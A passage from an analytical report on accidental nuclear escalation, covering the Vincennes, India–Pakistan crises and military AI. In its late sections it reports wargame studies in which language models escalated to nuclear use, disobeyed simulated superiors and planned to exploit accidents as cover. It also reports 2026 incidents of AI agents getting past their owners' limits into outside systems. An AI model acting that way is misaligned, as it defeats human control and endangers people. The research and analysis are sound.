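The crew's expectations contributed most to the error on the Vincennes. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners, so crews had learned that a suspicious aircraft was nearly always military. But ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas on 3 July, while Fogarty's inquiry listed eight F-14 patrols from there in about a week. On an ordinary day, an aircraft taking off from there was therefore about ten times as likely to be an airliner as an F-14. Even if the gun battle had made an F-14 ten times as likely as usual, the odds would only have been even. The false transponder code then seemed to confirm that the aircraft was an F-14, and the crew interpreted later information on that assumption. The crew of the Sides had heard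 many of the same warnings about Iran and still identified the aircraft correctly, so expectation was dangerous mainly in combination with the false code and the battle.

Both crews had too little time to correct their mistakes. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and the Patriot crew had about one. Fogarty observed that naval weapons "reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". According to intelligence given to the ship, an F-14 with ordinary bombs would have to come within two miles to attack, and waiting until then would have given Rogers about 75 more seconds. But he believed that it might carry longer-range missiles, in which case waiting would have exposed his crew.

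Skill had mixed effects. The Patriot crews' training protected troops from nine missiles, and better transponders and tighter criteria would probably have saved the Tornado. On the Vincennes, Rogers had sensibly moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, but this left a less experienced man in the post responsible for double-checking reports. Skill at hitting targets also made the errors fatal, since both of the cruiser's missiles struck the airliner.

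The Vincennes was also sent there because of its capabilities. Crowe justified sending an Aegis cruiser into such narrow waters by saying that it was the best defence against Iranian missiles on the coast, although he conceded that being so close to an airport deprived it of much of the warning time its radar normally provides. David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, wrote in 1989 that he thought the Vincennes's crew had wanted a chance to show what Aegis could do. Rogers's supporters deny that the ship was aggressive, but Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that it had been inside Iranian territorial waters when it shot down the airliner. If it had let the gunboats go, its crew would have had no battle to distract them and less reason to expect an attack from the air.

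## India and Pakistan: accidents between newer nuclear powers

India and Pakistan have smaller military budgets than the superpowers, less experience with nuclear weapons and far fewer of them. India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, and both countries tested weapons in May 1998. In 2025 outside experts estimated that each had fewer than 200 warheads, while SAC alone had about 2,900 ready for use during the Cuban missile crisis. The two countries should be more dangerous than the superpowers were if accidents depend mainly on experience, but safer if they depend mainly on the number of weapons handled.

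### The dispute over new nuclear states

Waltz (1981) made the best-known case for optimism in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Knopf (2002) explains in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* that optimists expect nuclear states to be very cautious, because any leader can see how much damage a nuclear war would do. They also think a state can easily build a force that can retaliate, by hiding its weapons or moving them around. An attacker with an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 hidden missiles would have only a 12 per cent chance of destroying them all. A state with such a force would not need to launch on warning.

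In *Less Is More*, a 1997 article that Knopf cites, Jordan Seng argued that small nuclear states also find it easier to control their weapons. A leader with a few dozen weapons can entrust them to a few people at a few sites. If the weapons are well hidden, the state does not need an elaborate system for launching them within minutes, and a simple, slow system has fewer ways to fail.

*The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* (Sagan, 2001) applied Sagan's theory of organisations to India and Pakistan and reached the opposite conclusion. Sagan accepted that their arsenals were smaller and simpler than those of the United States and the Soviet Union, but thought their structure mattered more than their size. The two countries share a border, so missiles would arrive within minutes and one error can lead to another before anyone can intervene. Armed forces with limited budgets also tend to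 buy more weapons and skimp on the expensive practices that help weapons survive an attack.

Sagan also found few independent checks. The Pakistani army controlled the country's arsenal, and no outside body reviewed its work. Civilians were in charge in India, but the director of its main nuclear weapons laboratory appointed the laboratory's safety board. The chairman of India's nuclear regulator lost his post after identifying safety problems at power reactors. Neither country had a programme like the American one, which screens people who handle nuclear weapons and used to disqualify 2.5 to 5 per cent of them each year. Pakistan has since announced such a programme, but outsiders cannot test how well it works.

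Sagan documented several accidents and false alarms. In January 2001 a factory manager in Hyderabad accidentally touched the start button of a small anti-tank missile on display for India's defence secretary, and the missile killed the programme's quality control officer. In 1988 an explosion at an ammunition dump near Rawalpindi made some Pakistani officials fear that an Indian attack had begun. Shortly before Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998, intelligence officers told the prime minister that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to bomb the test site. The officers may have misidentified an aircraft, or invented the threat to make him order the tests. None of these incidents involved a nuclear weapon, so they are weak evidence that new nuclear states are worse than old ones.

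The Kargil conflict of 1999 is harder for optimists to explain. Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and more than 1,000 soldiers died in the fighting that followed. According to Sagan, Pakistani officers apparently believed the nuclear balance allowed them to attack safely. This is a form of risk compensation, and Sagan worried that safety technology could have a similar effect. If the United States gave Pakistan better safety devices, Pakistan might decide it was now safe to fit warheads to its missiles and deploy them.

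### The BrahMos launch of March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, developed with Russia, took off from Sirsa in northern India and crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. It flew about 200 kilometres, according to Janes' *Technical fault causes Indian missile to crash in Pakistan*. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reports that it came down about 125 kilometres inside Pakistan and damaged a wall in a residential area but hurt nobody.

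Pakistan's military announced the next day that its air force had tracked a high-speed object from take-off until it crashed about seven minutes later. Pakistani officials said the missile was unarmed, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*. India did not publicly acknowledge the launch until 11 March. Pakistan complained that India had not warned it immediately, although the two armies have a hotline. The two countries notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but that arrangement does not cover accidental cruise missile launches.

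India first blamed the accidental firing of the BrahMos missile on a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August 2022 the air force announced that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. One was the commanding officer of the missile unit, according to ThePrint's *3 IAF officers sacked for accidental firing of BrahMos missile*.

The air force later gave the Delhi High Court more detail, as The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan* reports. A convoy was about to move missiles on a mobile launcher for an inspection, and its commander had not made sure that every missile's "combat connectors" were unplugged from a junction box. A connected missile could presumably receive a launch signal, but this does not explain what sent the signal. The air force was also defending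 itself in court, which gave it a reason to blame individuals rather than the launcher's design.

Pessimists would expect an accident like this. If the air force's account is right, someone missed a routine step and no lock or second check prevented the launch. Pakistan did not fire back, as optimists would expect. It summoned the Indian envoy and asked what India did to prevent accidental launches, according to Dawn. In the four-factor formula, pessimists were right about p, the chance that something goes wrong, and m, the chance that nobody stops it. Optimists were right about r, the chance that the response leads to war, but this was an easy test because nobody had died and the two countries were not in a crisis.

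The missile belonged to India's conventional forces, so the small size of India's nuclear arsenal did nothing to prevent the accident. Seng's argument is about control of nuclear weapons, but a conventional missile can also start a war between nuclear powers.

In a crisis the missile might have carried a warhead, and Pakistani radar operators could not have seen whether it was conventional or nuclear. The two days of public silence would also have been far more dangerous. According to Dawn, a BrahMos fired from northern India could reach Islamabad. India deliberately fired missiles of this type at Pakistan in May 2025. An accidental launch that week would have looked like another strike, and Pakistan would have had little reason to believe an Indian apology.

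### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, compares the two governments' accounts of the fighting that followed with independent evidence.

Shortly after midnight on 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorist groups. It avoided military targets to show restraint, but two of the sites were deeper in Pakistani Punjab than any India had hit since the 1971 war. Pakistan apparently shot down several Indian aircraft within hours. Over the next two nights it seems to have sent waves of drones into India, and India attacked Pakistani air defence radars with drones of its own. On the night of 9–10 May Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads,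 and India struck at least 11 military sites, including air bases.

India had never before used cruise missiles against Pakistan, Pakistan had never used ballistic missiles against India, and the two had never fought each other with armed drones on both sides. There are no reports of piloted aircraft entering the other country's airspace, and the total number of deaths appears to have been below 200. Many of the official claims are doubtful:

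| Claim | Made by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The strikes of 7 May killed more than 100 terrorists | India | Unlikely, because Pakistan expected an attack and had been moving people out of such sites |
| Pakistan shot down six Indian jets on 7 May | Pakistan | Supports up to four |
| Pakistan launched no drone attacks before the last night | Pakistan | Videos show Indian air defences firing on both earlier nights |
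| Six Indian missiles went astray and fell on Indian Punjab | Pakistan | None |
| India hit 11 military sites on 9–10 May | India | Satellite images confirm strikes on most of the air bases, but not on three radar sites |
| Pakistan did major damage to Indian air bases | Pakistan | No clear damage in satellite images; India admitted limited damage at four sites |

The denials made escalation harder to control. Because Pakistan denied its first drone attack, Pakistanis saw India's response on 8 May as new aggression. India described that response as equal in intensity to Pakistan's attack, but it hit targets in Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities. The Stimson Center concludes that by the last night, neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to retaliate or stop.

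India's targets on the last night included Nur Khan, an air base near Pakistan's capital. The Strategic Plans Division, which is responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning, has offices just over a kilometre away. In 2001 Sagan had warned that Indian officers were planning large conventional attacks on Pakistani air bases without discussing the danger that these could damage Pakistan's control of its nuclear weapons and pressure it to use them before losing them. When India did attack Pakistani air bases in 2025, its accurate weapons allowed it to hit Nur Khan without hitting the nuclear planners, but it probably would not have tried with less accurate ones.

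Skill in defence reduced the pressure to escalate. Indian air defences seem to have stopped most of the Pakistani drones and missiles, and a successful attack might have forced India to retaliate again or accept humiliation.

American officials became alarmed on 9 May, before the heaviest strikes, because of intelligence they have not described. Vice-President JD Vance telephoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn him of a dramatic escalation. The next morning Pakistan's military said the country's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled.

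According to a timeline Indian officials reportedly gave to parliament, Pakistan's director-general of military operations called his Indian counterpart on the hotline at 9:15 that morning but did not reach him. India says its officer was in meetings. The two officers spoke at 1:15 p.m. and agreed on a ceasefire at 3:30. President Trump said the United States had mediated it, while India insists the two sides settled it themselves. The Stimson Center finds that the officers agreed on the terms directly, but that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio played a major part by carrying messages between the two governments.

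Analysts mostly credit deliberate restraint for the outcome. According to the Stimson Center, both sides calibrated their attacks and nuclear war was not imminent, although each side's response sometimes surprised the other. In an argument close to Waltz's, BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes restraint in such crises to a shared fear of nuclear war and to each side's confidence that the other will not force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation.

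Analysts are less confident about the next crisis. The Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* warns that modernised forces on high alert leave little margin for error. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood points out that India and Pakistan failed to use their established channels and may need outsiders to help them stop fighting. In 1986–87, India also failed to use the hotline to explain a huge military exercise when Pakistan asked about it. Both governments declared victory in 2025, and each may conclude that the other will back down when faced with enough force. Sagan thought they had drawn the same lesson from Kargil.

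The 2025 fighting is better evidence about inadvertent escalation than about accidents, because no known accident widened it. But fighting makes accidents more likely. During a smaller clash in 2019, India shot down one of its own helicopters.

### Few weapons or long experience?

In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, Yusuf and Zeb (2026) count the fighting of 2025 as the sixth militarised crisis between India and Pakistan since 1998. None of the six led to nuclear war, but six crises are too few to show that the risk is low. If each had carried the same independent risk of nuclear war, that record would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a risk of up to 39 per cent per crisis.

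The number of warheads a country has is a poor measure of its accident risk. SAC's airborne alert usually involved only a few dozen of America's thousands of nuclear weapons, yet it led to the accidents at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule. A small arsenal that crews move around and keep ready could therefore have more accidents than a large one in storage. *Rethinking Command and Control* (2015) argues that insecurity comes from a state's nuclear posture rather than from proliferation itself. In 2001 India, and probably Pakistan, normally kept nuclear weapons separate from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them. India has since put nuclear missiles on submarines, where it is harder to keep warheads and missiles apart.

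The tight central control Seng describes may also weaken when it is needed most. Narang argues in *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3* that every nuclear state at some point gives others the ability to use its weapons, and that the question is when. A government that fears losing its capital within minutes has a reason to give others that ability early. Arceneaux (2023) finds in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that early delegation to lower commanders raises the risk of unintended nuclear escalation.

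An invented example shows how these effects combine. Suppose a small, inexperienced force has a hundredth as many occasions for an accident as a large, skilled one. On each occasion, it is three times as likely to make an error, and its errors are three times as likely to go uncaught. If both forces' leaders are equally likely to overreact, the small force's risk of accidental escalation is 9 per cent of the large one's. If the small force's leaders are ten times as likely to overreact, because missiles arrive in five minutes instead of thirty, the figure rises to 90 per cent.

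In peacetime, a less competent force with few weapons is therefore probably safer than a highly competent one with many, if warheads stay in storage. Most of that advantage could disappear in a crisis between neighbours. A small force with good locks, independent inspectors and a hotline that officers use would be safer than an inexperienced force of the same size, provided that its government did not respond to these safeguards by keeping more weapons ready.

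Better estimates would need records that neither government publishes. Neither has released a list of nuclear weapons accidents like the Pentagon's, and Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues note that secrecy limits what outside researchers can claim about nuclear command systems. The most useful records would show how often each country moves its warheads or fits them to missiles, and whether either did so in May 2025. The full Indian inquiry into the BrahMos launch might explain what sent the signal. Pakistani records from that evening could show what officers thought the missile was during its seven-minute flight, and whether they prepared to fire back.

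## Military AI: capability, overconfidence and escalation

Every armed force is new to artificial intelligence, including those that have handled nuclear weapons for eighty years. Officers know roughly how often an established type of aircraft crashes, but nobody has a comparable record for a program that identifies targets or drafts options for a commander. Anyone who relies on such a program is therefore partly guessing how often it will be wrong.

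### A competition in speed

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argues that military AI is not an arms race in Wallace's sense. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and armed forces were not spending much on it. One estimate put American defence research on AI at 5 billion dollars in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. That figure is six years old and a poor guide to current spending, but the dangers Scharre describes do not depend on it.

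Military AI could make war too fast to control. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond to rivals whose machines made faster decisions than people, "even if they're bad". A country that keeps people in charge of every step might lose to one that does not, so both automate. Neither ends up faster than the other, and both have forces that act before their leaders can stop them. Similarly, trading programs that act within milliseconds have contributed to sudden stock market crashes. Regulators now halt trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator could halt a fight between two navies.

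States may also field AI before they have tested it properly, as the race models would predict. A slow bureaucracy does not prevent this. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight. In 2019 the RAND Corporation found that the Pentagon's testing procedures were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Neither example shows that a foreign rival caused the haste or the poor testing.

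Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who wrote CNAS's *Technology Roulette*, doubts that better testing would be enough. He argues that superiority does not guarantee security, because complex and opaque systems will produce accidents even when the people using them are careful. He also sees little and declining benefit in keeping "humans in the loop", which usually means requiring a person's approval before a system acts. He would rather design systems that fail less harmfully, plan for losing control of some of them, and help rivals control theirs. Danzig gives no figure for the risk and thinks nobody can estimate it reliably.

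### Too much trust, then too little

Whether better AI makes accidents less likely may depend on how well its users understand it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who served in the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, compares a technology's actual performance with how well people think it performs. He expects the gap between the two to change over time.

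At first people overrate the technology, which leads to automation bias. Horowitz cites the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as an example. Accidents and disappointments then lower expectations while engineers keep improving the technology. This creates a trust gap, in which people reject a system that has become reliable. Union generals in the American Civil War, for instance, preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were ready for use. With enough experience, people's expectations come to match the technology's performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

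Overconfidence and distrust produce different mistakes. In this invented example, a program classifies 1,000 radar tracks at each stage:

| Stage | Program's errors | Errors that officers accept | Correct results that officers overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Trust gap | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Calibration | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Officers accept the fewest of a system's errors during the trust gap. Horowitz suggests that a little undeserved distrust of a system that reports missile attacks could therefore be useful. But distrust is dangerous if the system correctly identifies an alarm as false and the officers overrule it.

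Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest when a technology is good enough for armed forces to want it but still has serious faults. They will not deploy it if progress is slow, and engineers may fix the faults sooner if progress is fast. In Stafford and colleagues' race model, there is a similar danger when a technology has become just safe enough for cautious states to start using it.

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* gives several reasons to expect overconfidence in the United States, including a "can-do" military culture and programme managers who compete for money. In 1961 the US Army's research director told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of the Nike Zeus missile defence system. The only site of Safeguard, a later system that grew out of Nike Zeus, opened in 1975 and closed within months. The US Navy spent about 500 million dollars over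 fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun, then cancelled it in 2021, partly because the barrel wore out too quickly. This optimism wasted money but caused few accidents, because the faults were too obvious for the weapon to reach the fleet. An AI program that is right 98 per cent of the time could easily be deployed, because its faults would be harder to notice.

Horowitz calls his model notional. Some technologies never go through a period of hype, and there is hardly any evidence yet on how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems. Calibration may also be hard to keep. If developers replace a program every few months, officers who have learned where the old version fails may know little about the new one.

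### Why insecure states may take more risk

Horowitz expects the risk a state accepts from AI to depend mainly on how much it trusts its second-strike capability. A state that is sure it can retaliate after an attack gains little from launching faster. One that expects to lose its leaders or missiles in the first few minutes may prefer an unreliable machine to no retaliation.

For example, suppose two states each put the chance of a surprise attack at 1 per cent a year. The first thinks such an attack would have a 5 per cent chance of disarming it, and the second thinks 80 per cent. They therefore estimate their annual chances of being disarmed at 0.05 and 0.8 per cent. An automatic launch system would guarantee retaliation but carry a 0.1 per cent annual chance of starting a war by mistake. If both states consider a mistaken war as bad as losing the ability to retaliate, the first state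 should reject the system and the second should want it.

The behaviour of the United States and Russia fits this theory fairly well. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, especially because of its nuclear role. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a large nuclear weapon, although outsiders disagree about how close it is to deployment. But Russia also has a large nuclear arsenal, so fear of being disarmed may not be its main motive. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in automation to its belief that its conventional forces are weaker than America's, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. He thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation than a secure state would be. Autocrats also have another motive, because machines reduce their dependence on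 soldiers who might disobey.

AI could make a state feel less secure. Software that combines data from drones and other sensors might help an attacker find mobile missile launchers or submarines, which would strengthen counterforce. Horowitz is sceptical because a launcher can move after a drone sees it and before a missile arrives, and small underwater sensors have limited power and communicate poorly. But a rival has to act on what it believes the software can do. In 1983 the Soviet Union was already worried about American missiles that would not enter service for years, and a government today may find it even harder to judge how good another country's tracking software is.

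### The case for expecting caution

There are good reasons to think that armed forces will avoid the worst uses of AI. "Most important, militaries want their systems to work," Horowitz writes. Leaders also want to decide for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons, rather than leave that decision to a machine. In 2022, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for every step critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use.

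AI could also give leaders more time. Brzezinski estimated that a president might have as little as three minutes to decide on retaliation. A program that assessed a warning three minutes faster would double that time, and a leader with six minutes is more likely to wait for data from a second sensor.

That benefit depends on what governments do with the extra minutes. The general staffs of 1914 used every gain in speed to attack sooner. Training is also a problem. Programs of this kind learn from examples, and there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to use simulated attacks. The program could then perform very well in tests and still fail when a real event, such as the launch of an unusual research rocket, resembled nothing in the simulations.

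A ship's crew has every reason to want reliable navigation software but may not get it, because other people choose and write it. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines how flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents. One example is the navigation system of the USS John S. McCain, an American destroyer that collided with a tanker in 2017. According to the article, an accident at sea is one of the most likely triggers of a war between the United States and China.

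Even a state that keeps AI out of its nuclear forces could face more pressure to use nuclear weapons. If AI makes conventional war much faster, leaders may fear defeat before they have time to think, and give local commanders authority to launch. Horowitz replies that war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat. He acknowledges that this is less reassuring where the same command network serves both conventional and nuclear forces.

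### Putting language models in charge of a crisis

Researchers cannot observe AI in a real nuclear crisis, so they have simulated crises with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. An officer asking such a model for advice is a more realistic worry than a model being allowed to launch missiles, which nobody in this research proposes.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran an early experiment of this kind with models that are now long out of date. Eight copies of the same model each led an imaginary country for 14 turns. Every turn they chose from 27 actions, from peaceful negotiation to a nuclear attack, and another model summarised the consequences. The researchers ran each simulation ten times and scored the actions, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. These are the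 results when the game began without any conflict:

| Model | Violent but non-nuclear actions | Nuclear attacks | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

All the models tended to build up their armed forces, although disarmament was an option that improved political stability in the game. They often escalated suddenly. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers could find no reliable pattern. They note that people in similar wargames are usually more cautious. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that the models learned from writing on international relations, which covers how wars escalate more than how they de-escalate.

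Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game two of them led rival nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time, and each announced an intention before choosing an action, which did not have to match. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in all. Counting both sides when a model played a copy of itself, each model played 14 sides:

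| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Reached a strategic nuclear threat or beyond | Ended in all-out nuclear war | Games won against other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 | 4 of 12 |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. Opponents reduced their escalation after only a quarter of nuclear threats, signals and strikes.

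GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline it won six of eight, and the median of its highest escalation levels rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out war. Its opponents had come to expect restraint. In one game Claude was far ahead with a turn to go, took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats as weakness, and lost when GPT-5.2 issued a strategic nuclear threat. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may explain some of the change. The results still suggest that a model that seems safe in a test without time pressure may not be safe when waiting means defeat, a problem the German army also faced in 1914.

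Payne also built accidents into the game. With a small probability, the software replaced a model's action with a more escalatory one, and the opponent could not tell. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although a few footnotes in the paper describe those wars as choices. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wide campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the software replaced each with all-out war. The harm an accident could do depended on how far the models had already escalated on purpose. Similar accidents during a border skirmish would probably have left the countries well short of nuclear war.

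### How much a simulated crisis can show

Payne's game had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have done better. Studies with human players have had mixed results. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared people with six models in several geopolitical scenarios. The people and all six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the people were in the middle of the range.

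The setting may also encourage escalation. Payne told some of the models that an opportunity might not come again, and Rivera and colleagues gave the simulated countries conflicting goals. A model may play to win because the game seems to require it, so the results are a poor estimate of how often AI would recommend nuclear weapons in real life. However, an officer in a crisis might describe the situation to a model in similarly urgent language.

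*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models' answers change with the wording of a question and the country receiving the advice. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and at Scale AI, which Rivera and colleagues list among developers of military decision systems for the US government. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country and wording produced 9,514 questions, and the team put each one to eight models five times, with the options in random order.

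In the escalation scenarios, the eight models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 per cent (ERNIE 4.5) and 23 per cent (GLM-4.7) of the time. Most of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided escalation altogether more often than any other model (58 per cent), but it also used nuclear weapons most often (1.9 per cent). Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when they were also told that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was possible.

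The models also gave inconsistent answers when asked the same escalation question five times. All five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time, and at least four matched 67 per cent of the time. If the models had been equally inconsistent on every question, a rate of 43 per cent for five matching answers would imply about 83 per cent for at least four. The actual rate of 67 per cent suggests that they were consistent on some questions and erratic on others, and an officer who asked a question only once would not know which kind it was.

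According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) set out to test this possibility. Simulations like these can therefore show that a model is capable of recommending a nuclear strike and that small changes affect whether it does, but they are much less useful for predicting what it would recommend in a particular crisis.

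### Whether more capable models escalate less

Rivera and colleagues' results suggest that restraint came less from capability than from the later training in which developers use human ratings to make a model more helpful and less harmful. GPT-4 never launched a nuclear attack, while GPT-4-Base, which is from the same generation and differs mainly in not having had this training, launched the most. Comparing GPT-4 only with the less capable GPT-3.5 seems to support the optimists, but it leaves out this difference in training. The comparison with GPT-4-Base is imperfect too, since the same training also teaches a model to follow instructions, and GPT-4-Base may sometimes have misunderstood the game.

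Later studies do not show that restraint grows with capability. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues with 12 models, including some designed to reason at length before answering. Stronger reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices, and some models disobeyed their simulated superiors by launching nuclear strikes. In Payne's tournament, the most successful model, Claude Sonnet 4, used tactical nuclear weapons most often but never went on to all-out war. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, one of the older models had the lowest nuclear rate.

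*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight newer models in a dispute between allies over Greenland. Claude Opus 4.7 escalated least and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 most, but all eight escalated more when the instructions emphasised coercion. The study counted economic pressure and harsh public statements as escalation, so its results are not comparable with those of a nuclear game. To separate the effects of capability from those of training, researchers would need to run several generations of one developer's models through the same crises many times, alongside human players. If the newer models were consistently calmer, even under a deadline, the optimists' case would be much stronger.

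For now, the evidence better supports the view that an AI system, like an armed force, can be skilled without being restrained. Payne's models predicted their opponents fairly well in games without deadlines and built up reputations that they then exploited, but none of this led them to make concessions.

### When capable agents go too far

An AI system's capability may also affect how far the effects of its errors spread. In incidents at AI companies in 2026, some agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, reached computer systems outside the companies running them. A less capable agent could have made the same initial mistake, but it would probably have got stuck before it affected anyone else.

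Greater capability can therefore increase the total harm even if the agent behaves better. If a new agent oversteps its limits half as often as the old one, but is three times as likely to reach an outside system when it does, such incidents become 50 per cent more common, and more common still if its owners trust it enough to give it more work. In the four-factor formula, better behaviour lowers p, wider use raises N, and skill at getting past obstacles raises m, the chance that nothing stops the error in time.

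These incidents involved companies, not armies, and no government had to decide within minutes whether it was under attack. A military agent that strayed into a rival's command network could be far more dangerous, because the rival might see preparation for a first strike. But an armed force would probably keep such an agent on a more isolated network. The incidents are good evidence that capable agents can get past the limits their owners intended, but they provide little evidence of how a rival state would respond.

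### What states have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said something similar, according to Jensen and colleagues. Their list omits Israel and North Korea, and Horowitz thinks North Korea might be among the states most tempted by automation.

A promise of human control prevents a machine from launching missiles by itself, but it does not cover the advice the human receives. A president could make the final decision after one program had identified an attack, another had estimated its size and a third had listed the options. This is why Danzig expects so little from humans in the loop. The promise would protect more if it also guaranteed people enough time and independent information to reject a machine's assessment, as officers had in 1979, when they compared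 NORAD's display with data from the sensors.

In 2023 the United States introduced a broader declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and sixty countries have endorsed it. Horowitz also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement set up ways for the two navies to notify each other and share information, and Horowitz thinks it slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. Under a version for AI, states could tell each other where they are deploying autonomous ships or aircraft and quickly report malfunctions.

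Such an agreement would be harder to apply to software than to ships. A captain can see that another vessel has turned towards him, but not whether a person or a program turned it. Inspection would not easily solve this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make catastrophic decisions. States could share safety methods instead, as with coded locks on nuclear weapons, but Horowitz says it is still unclear which methods would make a rival's AI safer without making it more effective.

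In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI. It could serve the same purpose as the 1963 hotline, but officers would have to use it promptly, which India did not do with its own hotline after the BrahMos launch. The other side would also have to believe their explanation. In Payne's games some models planned to exploit their own accidents, either as cover for a deliberate escalation or to seem more reckless than they were. A government that suspects this will want evidence, such as the records of the system that failed, but those records may reveal what the other side's armed forces most want to keep secret.
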